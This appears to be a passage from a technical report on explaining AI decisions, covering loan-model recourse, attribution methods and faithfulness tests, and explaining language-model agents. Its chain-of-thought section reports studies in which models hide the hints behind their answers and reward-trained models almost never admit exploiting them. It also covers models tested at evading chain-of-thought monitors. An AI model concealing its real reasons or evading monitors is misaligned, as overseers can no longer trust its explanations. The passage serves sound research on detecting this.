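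Advice is less likely to expire if it is cautious enough that a large share of plausible future models would accept it. The refused applicant, for example, would be told both to reduce the debt and to wait until the late payment is no longer recent. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2026) tested three such methods in 7,020 runs on 39 datasets. More durable advice tended to push people further towards the typical profile of those who already succeed, usually members of the majority. In most settings, it also widened the gap between demographic groups in how much they had to change.

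Ganesh and colleagues would make the provider partly responsible for keeping its advice valid. Developers can usually train many models of about equal accuracy, so they could deploy the one that approves the most applicants who followed earlier advice. If a randomly chosen model has a probability p of approving such an applicant, the chance that at least one of k models does so is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at 30% and ten models, that is 97%. But this is the chance for one applicant, and the bank has to use the same model for everybody. In the experiments, even the best available model did not always approve everyone who had followed the advice.

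Wachter and colleagues suggested the simpler remedy of keeping the old model for that applicant or promising by contract to approve them if they meet the stated terms within a certain time. The bank would then lend to some people whom its new model rates as too risky. If the higher threshold reflects a real rise in defaults, the promise could harm the applicant too. A bank unwilling to accept these risks should date its advice and say that the rules may change.

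### Rules and similar cases

Anchors, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2018 after LIME, does the reverse of a counterfactual search. It finds which facts about the applicant were enough to secure the outcome, whatever the other facts had been. The method starts with an empty rule and adds conditions, testing each version on sampled inputs that satisfy it, until nearly all of them get the same decision. Under the earlier assumptions about the bank's applicants, the model refuses 10% of those with high debt, 50% of those with a late payment and 100% of those with both. The rule is "high debt and a late payment", and it covers 5% of applicants. From this rule, the officer can see that income could not have saved the application, which neither counterfactual shows. For an opaque model, the guarantee is only statistical and holds for inputs like those sampled. At a threshold of 0.65,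 either "high debt" or "late payment" would be enough on its own, so the bank would again have a choice of explanations.

Explanation by example shows similar cases from the training data. A loan officer might see the five earlier borrowers most like the applicant and whether they repaid. Mothilal and colleagues mention another approach, which selects typical cases along with cases they represent poorly. Examples are easy to grasp, but the bank's formula never looks up earlier borrowers, so their files illustrate the data without showing how the model reached 0.30. Examples can show how a model reached its prediction if it works by averaging the outcomes of past cases. The bank will also have few examples of how people like the refused applicant repaid, because it refuses most of them. The nearest approved applicant can serve as a realistic counterfactual, since the file belongs to a real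 person. For the same reason, the bank should not send that file to the refused applicant. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Survey of Privacy-Preserving Model Explanations* that explanations can reveal sensitive details from the training data.

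## Explaining decisions of language models and agents

Attributions and counterfactuals assume a fixed list of features, like the three in the loan model. A language model takes free text instead, and an agent, a language model that can call software tools, also looks up much of its own input. Suppose the bank uses an agent to process expense claims, and an employee claims 84 euros for a dinner. The agent opens the receipt, looks up the travel policy and the employee's earlier claims, and rejects the claim with the explanation "The dinner exceeded the limit of 60 euros per person." That may well be the reason, but the agent generated this explanation the same way it generates any other text, and the bank has no formula to check it against.

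### Why the earlier methods fit poorly

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The claim, the receipt and the policy together might contain 5,000 of them, so exact Shapley values would take 2^5000 model runs. Sampling would make the calculation feasible, but 5,000 tiny shares would not help the employee. Tokens also depend on one another for their meaning, and deleting them at random, as LIME does with words, produces broken text unlike most of what the model saw in training.

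These methods also need a number to explain, but the agent produces sentences. An engineer can use the probability of rejection as that number, but the explanation then covers only the decision, not the rest of the message, such as advice on how to resubmit the claim.

Language models usually pick each token at random according to calculated probabilities, so an agent reviewing a bank employee's claim may reject it in one run and approve it in the next. If the agent rejected 11 out of 20 identical copies of the claim, no fact in the file could explain why the employee's claim was rejected rather than approved. The bank would do better to admit that the case was close and have a person decide it.

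Finally, an agent reaches its decision over several steps. It may skip the second page of a receipt and later reject the claim for missing information that was on that page. An explanation of the last step alone would not reveal the mistake.

### What models leave out of their reasons

A language model can write its reasons before its answer, in a "chain of thought", or after it. Developers train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought because this improves their answers to hard questions. A chain of thought looks like an explanation, and many people treat it as one. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model.

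Researchers often test the reasons a model gives by planting an influence in the prompt and checking whether the model mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023, for example by adding a supposed expert's answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that the suggestions changed the models' answers but that the chains of thought didn't mention them.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models, adding six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Models that had learned in training to exploit such hints for reward mentioned them in less than 2% of cases.

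Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. In 69.7% of these cases, another language model judged that the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint. Young also ran a cruder search for keywords such as "professor" in both the chain of thought and the final answer.

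| Model | Reasoning acknowledged the hint (judge) | Keyword in reasoning | Keyword in final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

The exact percentages depend on the method. A second way of judging the same cases gave an overall rate of 82.6% and raised Qwen3.5-27B's rate from 68.3% to 98.9%. DeepSeek-R1 also did much better than in Anthropic's test, which Young suspects is partly because his hints were more explicit.

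The gap between the last two columns matters for the expense claim because the employee sees only the final answer. Young thinks the models suppress the hint in that answer. However, the prompt required only a choice among four options, so there was little reason to mention the hint. Either way, if the bank's vendor provides the chain of thought, the bank should store it with the message to the employee.

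How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its kind. They did so in 79.4% of cases when the hint was presented as coming from an unauthorised look at the answer key, 53.9% when it was presented as an expert's opinion, and 35.5% when it was presented as the model's own earlier answer. An expense file is more likely to contain influences of the last two kinds, such as a manager's opinion or the outcome of an earlier claim.

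### When stated reasoning is informative

A model that doesn't mention a hint may have given an incomplete explanation rather than a false one. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, tested this by generating 128 chains of thought per question. When the hint came from a professor, one small model had close to a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while two others stayed below 50%. When the hint was hidden in metadata or formatting, extra attempts made little difference. Reading several chains of thought for the same expense claim may therefore reveal an influence that the first one omitted, but an influence could still exist even if none of them mentions it.

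METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) makes a stronger case for stated reasoning. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave three models maths problems they could not solve, along with clues to the answers, so a correct answer meant the model had used the clue. The models often failed to mention simple clues. But when a clue was too complex to use without written steps, METR found only three of 21,272 runs in which a model plausibly neither showed those steps nor mentioned the clue.

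METR also had another model read the chains of thought and judge whether the first model had used a clue. The second model detected 99.3% of the runs with a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those without one. This is impressive, but less useful where hidden influences are rare. If they affected one expense claim in 100, about four out of five flagged claims would be false alarms.

The expense claim may also be too easy for METR's main result to apply. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used two methods to find when a model settles on its answer. One used probes, which are small classifiers trained on the model's internal activity, and the other cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once. On questions that mostly require recall, both methods could often predict the final answer long before a reader of the chain of thought could. On harder science questions,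 DeepSeek-R1's internal activity and written reasoning moved towards the answer at nearly the same rate. GPT-OSS-120B still showed a gap between the two, though a smaller one than on the easy questions.

Agents can also settle on an action early. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict from a model's internal activity whether it would call a tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. When they altered that activity, the decision changed in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the chain of thought often justified the new decision.

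Newer models can do more without writing down their reasoning. Gould and Ward (2026), in *Think Fast*, estimate that without any written reasoning, GPT-5.5 can complete half of the tasks that take a person about three minutes, and that the length of task models can handle this way has doubled roughly every year. A clerk might need about three minutes to check a restaurant receipt against a policy.

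OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) stated that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor through its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI had instructed the model to avoid detection. OpenAI also found that Astra violated safety restrictions less often overall. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) compared what three leading developers had disclosed by mid-October. Google DeepMind had also reported that its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, was harder to monitor, although its reasoning remained legible and informative. Anthropic's tests still found unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in more powerful models. None of the three published a full set of faithfulness tests, and their methods differ too much for a direct comparison.

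For the bank, the practical question is whether a stated reason helps someone predict what the agent would do with a slightly different claim. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, most of them descriptions of people such as patients or employees. Other language models saw the first decision and predicted the second, once with the stated reason and once without it. The measure is

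(accuracy with the reason − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If accuracy rose from 80% to 86%, the reason would have removed 30% of the errors. Across the 18 models, the share removed ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's reasons for its own decision were also more useful than the reasons other models wrote for the same decision, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model's account of itself contains some information that an outsider couldn't supply.

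However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not intervening, but chose to swerve when Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women. The principle sounds reasonable, and only the second run shows that it did not determine the model's choice.

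### Which passages mattered

Attribution becomes manageable again if the bank treats whole passages as features. The expense agent's input has four main parts: the claim form, the receipt, the policy and the employee's earlier claims. There are 16 ways to include or omit them, so testing each combination 20 times would take 320 runs. The bank can use the share of rejections for each combination as its score, then calculate Shapley values from these scores as it would for the loan model.

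Omitting a passage can create a new reason for rejection, though. An agent without a policy may reject the claim because it can't find the rules. It is usually better to replace the passage with a realistic alternative, such as the same policy with a limit of 100 euros. When information is repeated, changing only one copy may have no effect. If the claim form also states the 60-euro limit, an analyst who changes only the policy could wrongly conclude that the limit didn't matter.

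The agent should also write new reasoning in each run. If the analyst changes the policy but keeps the original chain of thought, in which the agent already concluded that the dinner was too expensive, the agent will probably reject the claim again even if the new policy allows it.

Many systems prompt the model to cite retrieved documents, for example "travel policy, section 4.2". The model generates this citation like the rest of its answer, so it is part of the stated reasoning. A clerk can check whether section 4.2 exists and contains a 60-euro limit. But the agent could cite the right section and still have rejected the claim for another reason, so the bank also has to rerun the claim with a different limit in that section and see whether the decision changes.

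Attribution can also test the model's stated reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava describe CC-SHAP, a method that compares how much each part of the input contributed to the answer with how much it contributed to the reasoning. If the earlier claims strongly affected the rejection but hardly affected the stated reasoning, the explanation probably leaves something out. A close match is weaker evidence, because the same passage can influence the answer and the reasoning in different ways.

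### Tracing the model's internal features

Researchers can also look for reasons in the model's internal activity. In 2025, Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which trace how a model gets from one prompt to one output. To make a graph, researchers replace part of the model with an approximation built from features, which are patterns of internal activity that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts. They then map which features influenced which others. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, the graph showed one path estimating the sum and another working out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the method taught in school of carrying the 1.

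A graph describes the approximation, so the researchers check it by suppressing a feature in the original model and seeing whether the output changes as the graph predicts. They reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Boppana and colleagues count attribution graphs among the tools that scale poorly to very long texts, a serious limitation for an agent that reads a whole expense file.

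A newer method looks for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how each pattern of internal activity affects the model's later output, averaged over many contexts, as MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains. If the lens found the concept "suspicious" while the expense agent was reading the employee's earlier claims, but the word never appeared in the agent's reasoning, the bank could then test whether suspicion caused the rejection. The finding alone would not establish this, because an average effect may not hold for this claim. Most of the model's processing also takes place outside the patterns the lens detects.

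Natural language autoencoders, another recent approach, describe a model's internal activity in ordinary sentences and evaluate each description by how well the original activity can be reconstructed from it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares this test with the one developers use for chains of thought, which is whether the answer is right. In both cases, a text can pass without stating what produced the output.

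All of these methods need access to the model's internal activity, which a bank that rents a model usually doesn't have. A bank with an open model could try some of them itself. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the Jacobian lens on an open model.

### The record of inputs and tool calls

The bank can always keep a record of what the agent did, even if it doesn't own the model. The record should contain the instructions, the model version and settings, every tool call, and the full text that each tool returned. For the rejected claim, it might show that the agent opened the receipt, retrieved the policy and looked up the employee's five most recent claims. One of those claims contained a reviewer's comment, "Second unclear claim this year", which the agent's explanation did not mention.

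The software around the agent writes this record, so the bank doesn't have to rely on the agent's own account. The bank can compare the record with the policy server and claims database logs to check that nothing is missing. The record is especially useful for exposing false statements. If the agent says it checked the policy but never retrieved it, that statement is false unless the bank had already included the policy in the instructions. OWASP's advice to compare an agent's stated intent with its tool calls, covered in a later section, relies on the same kind of record.

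But the record shows only that the agent received the reviewer's comment, not whether the comment affected the decision. Secure Controls Framework's *Explainability* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of security controls, calls for organisations to explain significant agent actions in terms people can understand and to let users contest the outcome. A list of tool calls alone would hardly meet that standard, but it does give the bank what it needs to repeat the decision under controlled conditions.

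### Rerunning the rejected claim

The bank can test the agent's stated reason. If the agent rejected the dinner because it cost more than 60 euros, it should approve an otherwise identical dinner that cost less. The bank lowers the price below 60 euros and reruns the agent with the same model version, instructions and settings. It supplies the stored tool results instead of live ones, because the policy may have changed since, and it disables any tool that sends messages or makes payments.

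The bank then lowers the price from 84 to 54 euros. It has to do this on the claim form, on the receipt and anywhere else the amount appears, since a mismatch could itself lead to a rejection. The record suggests a second candidate, so the bank also tests the file without the reviewer's comment. With invented results, 20 runs of each version might look like this:

| Version of the file | Rejections in 20 runs |
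|---|---|
| As submitted (84 euros, with the comment) | 19 |
| 54 euros, with the comment | 18 |
| 84 euros, without the comment | 17 |
| 54 euros, without the comment | 2 |

The price and the comment were each enough for a rejection. The third row shows that the agent still rejects most claims for 84 euros when the comment is removed. Someone who tested only the price would see rejections fall from 19 to 18, a difference that could easily be chance, and might wrongly conclude that the agent had made up its reason. The agent's sentence was accurate but incomplete, and an employee who relied on it would have expected a 54-euro dinner to pass.

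If the third row had shown 2 rejections instead of 17, the price would have had little effect, and the stated reason would have been false. If the second row had shown 2 rejections and the third 19, the reason would have passed the test. The bank should also read the explanations from the reruns. If the agent rejects a 54-euro dinner for exceeding a 60-euro limit, its explanation is plainly wrong. If it now cites the employee's earlier claims, it has revealed the factor it left out before.

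The number of runs limits how much the bank can conclude. With 18 rejections in 20 runs, the true rejection rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%. Twenty runs are enough to distinguish 18 rejections from 2, but not to detect a factor that changes one decision in ten. The reruns measure how the agent tends to treat such a file, but the original rejection was a single run that chance may have influenced.

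In this case the bank can tell the employee that both the price and the earlier comment counted against the claim. It can also stop the agent from retrieving reviewers' comments if its policy doesn't allow them to affect new claims. The test took 80 runs, which is practical for a contested rejection but probably not for every claim. For the rest, the bank could test a random sample each month and record how often the test supports the stated reason.

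## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

The bank tested the expense agent's stated reason by changing the file and running the agent again. It can test a counterfactual the same way, by running the model once without the late payment and checking whether it approves the applicant. An attribution is harder to check because no single application has a score that would confirm a share of −0.25 for the late payment. Schuster and Boge point out that researchers usually have no correct answer to compare an explanation with. Engineers therefore rely on several indirect tests. The simplest need only the model's outputs, while others require access to its weights or the means to retrain it.

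### Changing the features named

An attribution should predict what happens to the score when somebody changes the features. In 2019, Yeh and colleagues turned this idea into a measure called infidelity:

infidelity = E[ (φ·δ − [s(x) − s(x − δ)])² ]

Here x is the applicant's input, δ is a change to it, s is the score and φ is the list of attributions. The product φ·δ is the difference in score that the attributions predict, and the square brackets contain the actual difference. E is the average over the changes the engineer chooses, and lower values are better.

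Two of the refused applicant's earlier attributions serve as a test. One compares the applicant with (0,0,0), someone with none of the three features, and the other with (1,1,0), the same person without the late payment. Suppose an engineer sets one feature at a time to 0:

| Feature undone | Its actual effect on the score | Attribution against (0,0,0) | Attribution against (1,1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
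| Stable income | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0 |
| High debt | −0.30 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Late payment | −0.30 | −0.25 | −0.30 |
| Mean squared error | | 0.0017 | 0.033 |

By this test, the attribution against (0,0,0) is much more faithful. But if the bank only wants to explain why the applicant did worse than they would have without the late payment, the only change that matters is removing the late payment. The errors are then 0.0025 for the attribution against (0,0,0) and 0 for the one against (1,1,0), so the ranking reverses even though the model, the applicant and the attributions are the same.

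The result also depends on how many features the test changes at once. LIME's attribution from the nearest copies of the application, (+0.10, −0.30, −0.30), is exact when one feature changes but counts the joint deduction twice when both problems are removed. Averaged over all seven ways of undoing one, two or three features, the error is 0.0029 for LIME and 0.0014 for the Shapley values computed against (0,0,0).

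A related measure, faithfulness correlation, checks only whether larger attributions go with larger changes in the score. Changing one input at a time gives a perfect correlation of 1 for the attribution against (0,0,0) and 0.5 for the one against (1,1,0). Attributions ten times too small would also get 1, so this measure can confirm the ranking of reasons but not their amounts.

Two other tests suit explanations that name a few facts without giving numbers, as a refusal letter does. DeYoung and colleagues proposed them in 2020 for models that classify text:

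sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only the named features)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without the named features)

The score s has to measure support for the decision in question. For a refusal, the bank can use 1 minus the approval score, which is 0.70 for the applicant. Low sufficiency is good, because it means that the named facts produce the refusal by themselves. High comprehensiveness is good, because it means that the refusal depends on them. With missing features set to 0, the loan model gives these results:

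| Facts named as reasons | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| High debt and late payment | −0.10 | 0.50 |
| Late payment only | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Stable income only | 0.50 | −0.10 |

Naming both problems scores best on both tests. Its sufficiency score is below zero because the test also removes the applicant's income, which had counted in their favour. Naming only the late payment scores moderately well on comprehensiveness but poorly on sufficiency, because the bank approves people whose only problem is a late payment. A letter that listed every fact on file would always score 0 on sufficiency, so engineers should compare only lists of the same length.

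The two tests can also give conflicting results. In the alternative model that refuses anyone with either problem, the late payment alone is enough for a refusal, so its sufficiency is −0.10. Its comprehensiveness is 0, because the debt still causes a refusal after the late payment is removed.

All of these tests require the engineer to replace whatever is removed, so unrealistic records can distort them as they can distort Shapley values. A test known as ROAR avoids this by retraining the model without the features that the explanation ranks highest. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their comparison of tests because it alters the model itself. This is a serious drawback for the bank, because a model retrained without debt might use renting in its place, and the bank would learn little from it about the model that refused the applicant.

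### Near-identical inputs and new random seeds

Two nearly identical applicants should get nearly identical explanations. The bank's model treats debts of 24,000 and 24,100 euros as equally high, so any difference between the explanations would come from the explanation method. Leonelli cites a 2018 study by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola as evidence that small changes to an input can dramatically change a post-hoc explanation while the prediction stays the same. Leonelli considers this unavoidable when a simple formula approximates a complex model.

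Some instability in explanations comes from the model itself, however. An applicant with a debt of 19,900 euros should get a different explanation from one with 20,100, because the bank's threshold for high debt lies between them. An engineer who finds conflicting explanations for two similar applicants should therefore check whether the model also responds to them differently, for example by removing the late payment from both and comparing how the model's output changes.

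Stability alone is weak evidence that an explanation matches the model. Software that gave low income as the reason for every refusal would be stable, but it would be wrong whenever an applicant was refused for another reason. Schuster and Boge therefore require each method to show consistency across related cases before it is compared with other methods, but they don't consider consistency sufficient.

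Many methods use random samples, so engineers should also rerun the same explanation with a new seed, the number that starts the random generator. For the refused applicant, whose debt and late payment have equal Shapley values, two runs that each use an odd number of random orders will produce different main reasons half the time. The bank can average over more orders, but for a tie it's better to report both facts as equally important.

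Changing the seed used to train the model tests whether explanations depend on the training run. If correlated features leave the weights undetermined, as in the earlier scorecard example, explanations from several runs may differ. If they do, the bank learns that the order of its reasons depends on chance in training, which no explanation of a single model would reveal.

El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, tested whether an attempt to make a model fairer affected its explanations. Their model predicts which articles applicants to the European Court of Human Rights say a state has violated. During training, they added a penalty meant to reduce stereotyped associations. The penalty left accuracy and the measured differences between demographic groups unchanged, but the sufficiency of the model's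 SHAP explanations worsened with all five training seeds. When they shuffled the word pairs the penalty relied on, so that it no longer targeted stereotypes, the explanations worsened just as much.

The bank should repeat its tests after every retraining, even if accuracy has not changed. It also can't rely on the quality of explanations instead of measuring how the model treats different groups.

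### Randomised weights and planted causes

A neural network's weights contain what it has learned. If replacing them with random numbers leaves an explanation unchanged, the explanation does not depend on what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied this test to saliency maps, which are pictures showing how much each pixel contributed to an image model's output. They randomised the weights one layer after another, starting nearest the output, and compared each new map with the original.

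Maps made from plain gradients and from GradCAM, a method that uses the network's last image-processing layer, changed when the trained network was replaced with a random one, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced almost the same maps for both networks. Adebayo and colleagues found that these maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without using a model or training data. An analyst who sees a bird's outline highlighted may conclude that the model recognised the bird, when the method has only traced the outline.

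Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The bird remained visible in its maps after several layers had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by size of attribution stayed similar. But when the ranking also took the signs of the attributions into account, its correlation with the original fell to zero almost immediately. This is probably because the formula multiplies each slope by the difference between the input and the reference. With a black reference image, a black pixel gets 0 whatever the weights are, so the object's shape remains visible. Similarly, with (0,0,0) as the reference, an applicant with no late payment gets 0 for that feature in every possible loan model.

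In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels in the training data and trained new networks on them until they had memorised more than 95% of the examples. These networks had learned no real connection between images and labels, so they did no better than guessing on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero. Boosted trees have no layers of weights to randomise, but the bank could run this second test on them by shuffling the records of which past borrowers repaid.

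A method that fails the weight test may still be useful. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the images. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation also passed. With a single object on a plain background, even a faithful map may look much like one from a random network, because there is little else to highlight. Passing is also weak evidence, since it shows only that the explanation depends on the weights in some way.

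The two-object images illustrate a more direct test, in which the engineer plants a cause and checks whether the explanation identifies it. The bank could add a meaningless branch code to its training data, label every past applicant who has that code as a defaulter, and train a copy of the model. The engineer then changes the code on a few applications to confirm that the copy relies on it. If it does, any explanation of a refusal caused by the code should name the code.

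The bank should also include a feature it knows the model ignores. SHAP with conditional values would fail this check on the earlier example, where it gave renting half the credit for the effect of debt. A method that passes both checks may still miss weaker or more complicated causes, because a planted cause is usually simple and strong. Günther and colleagues make a similar point about mathematical guarantees. LIME provably recovers the weights of a linear model, but people mostly want explanations of models that are far from linear.

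### Why the tests disagree

The ranking of the refused applicant's two attributions reversed when the engineer tried a different set of changes. Shanklin and colleagues show that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each give the best score to a different explanation of the same output. Their example has four yes-or-no features, all present, and an output of 20. Removing features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1.

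| Main features according to the explanation | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The explanation that names features 1 and 2 correctly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, so its infidelity is 0. Yet the model gives a score of 1 to an input with only those two features. Most of feature 1's effect comes from its combination with the other features, which a list of individual effects cannot show.

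Shanklin and colleagues reconstructed eight published measures in a common form and found that they differ in three choices: which altered inputs to try, what response from the model counts as a success, and how to combine the results. They argue that the measures assess different things. "Faithful" means accurate, and nobody can judge whether a statement is accurate without first settling what it means. A list of two facts might mean that the refusal depended on them, or that they were enough to cause it. On this view, the bank should choose the test that fits what it tells the reader.

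The bank's letter to the refused applicant can be tested this way, sentence by sentence:

| Statement in the letter | Altered application | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two facts led to the refusal, and income did not change the result | No stable income | 0.20, refuse |
| With only the debt, we would have approved | No late payment | 0.60, approve |
| With only the late payment, we would have approved | No high debt | 0.60, approve |

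Three model runs are enough to check the whole explanation, without averaging results or choosing between measures. An opaque model with thirty features would take more work, because the claim that two facts were enough to determine the decision, whatever else was on file, covers a huge number of combinations. The bank would have to test a sample of them and weaken the claim accordingly.

It can be hard to settle what the list of reasons in an American credit notice means. Shanklin and colleagues examined the Wells Fargo procedure of Nair and colleagues, which names the factors with the largest Shapley values. They proved that selecting a fixed number of reasons this way is equivalent to maximising a particular faithfulness correlation. A lender that selected its reasons this way and then used that correlation to test their quality would therefore always pass.

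Other tests can give different answers. In the earlier example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high credit use add 4 to the log odds of default only in combination, while missed payments add 3 and inquiries 2.5. A notice has room for two reasons:

| Reasons named | Drop in log odds if the applicant corrects both | Rise in log odds from these two alone |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments and inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 |
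| Missed payments and credit use | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Credit use and short history | 4.0 | 4.0 |

An explanation that names missed payments and credit use scores best on comprehensiveness, because correcting them would help most. The best pair for sufficiency is missed payments and inquiries, which is also the Shapley selection.

According to Shanklin and colleagues, the law does not settle the matter. Regulation B requires lenders to give the principal reasons but doesn't specify how to divide a joint effect. Congress wanted the notices to discourage discrimination and to help applicants find errors or improve their position, and the second purpose supports naming credit use. But ranking facts by how much the result would change if each were removed alone fails when either of two facts is enough to trigger a penalty, because removing one changes nothing and neither would appear in the notice.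 Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open. A lender that has found the joint effect could avoid the problem by naming credit use and short history as one combined reason beside missed payments, which together account for 7 on both tests.

### When methods disagree about the same decision

Many data scientists compare the outputs of several explanation methods instead of testing one against the model. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. Nearly all thought the numbers themselves were not comparable across methods.

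Krishna and colleagues built their measures of disagreement on these answers. The simplest is feature agreement:

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

Stricter versions count a feature only if it also has the same rank, the same sign or both. Even the strictest version doesn't compare the amounts attributed to each feature. When the refused applicant is compared with all applicants, the late payment gets −0.25 and the debt gets −0.13. When the comparison is with applicants who scored 0.50 or 0.60, they get −0.27 and −0.03. The top two features have the same ranks and signs in both explanations, so agreement is perfect, even though the debt's amount is about three quarters smaller in the second.

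Krishna and colleagues then applied LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods to data about people, news texts and images. For a neural network that predicts whether the COMPAS tool rates a defendant as high risk, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was generally stronger on German credit data, which have 20 features instead of seven. For news texts, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. Random sampling probably explains little of the disagreement, because the researchers used large samples or increased the sample size until the results settled.

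LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on images when both divided the image into the same patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, had a correlation of 0.001 when they ranked individual pixels.

Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they may answer different questions. A gradient describes how the model's output responds to a tiny change in the input, while integrated gradients divide up the whole difference between the output for this input and the output for a reference input. But a loan officer who doesn't know this can't tell which of two conflicting explanations to use. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to about two dozen researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either followed an arbitrary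 rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Agreement between explanation methods does not prove that they are correct either. Schuster and Boge see value in consistent results from methods that are prone to different errors, but warn that all the methods may still be wrong. Methods with similar formulas will naturally agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods disagree less about them. A bank that did this would get more consistent explanations, but that consistency would be poor evidence that they were right. Rerunning the model on altered applications is a better way to decide between two methods than counting how many other methods agree with each.

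### What attributions cannot tell a reader

Even when calculated perfectly, attributions from methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients can be no better than random guessing at showing how a model responds to small changes in a given input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a wide class of models.

The theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the score and the average score of the reference inputs:

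Σ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Linearity and completeness both sound desirable, and people often cite completeness as an advantage of SHAP.

An example shows why completeness causes the problem. Suppose a different loan model uses only the amount of debt, and gives 0.70 to someone with no debt and 0.40 to an applicant who owes 24,000 euros. Completeness requires the attribution for the applicant's debt, relative to no debt, to be −0.30, however the score changes between those two amounts. In one version of the model, the score falls steadily as debt rises, so repaying 1,000 euros raises it to about 0.41. In another, the score falls to 0.30 at 20,000 euros and then climbs back to 0.40 at 24,000, so repaying 1,000 euros lowers it to about 0.38.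 The attribution is the same in both versions, but the applicant needs opposite advice about repaying 1,000 euros.

The theorem rests on two assumptions. First, the feature takes many values, and at least some reference inputs lie outside the range of changes that interest the reader. Second, the class of possible models can combine almost any behaviour near the applicant with almost any behaviour further away, as neural networks of reasonable size can. The bank's original model, with its three yes-or-no features, meets neither assumption.

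"No better than guessing" also refers to the worst case, because Bilodeau and colleagues require a reader's conclusion to hold for every model in the class. A bank could narrow that class by forcing its model never to raise the score as debt rises, which would exclude the version that penalises repayment. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, in theory and in experiments on eight datasets, so the problem isn't confined to contrived models.

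Two common inferences are therefore unsafe. A negative attribution for debt does not mean that less debt would help, and an attribution of zero does not mean that the model ignores the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that drew the second inference, treating eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero as having no effect on patients' survival. They recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then querying the model repeatedly. For the applicant, that means scoring the application with a debt of 23,000 euros, then 22,000, and so on.

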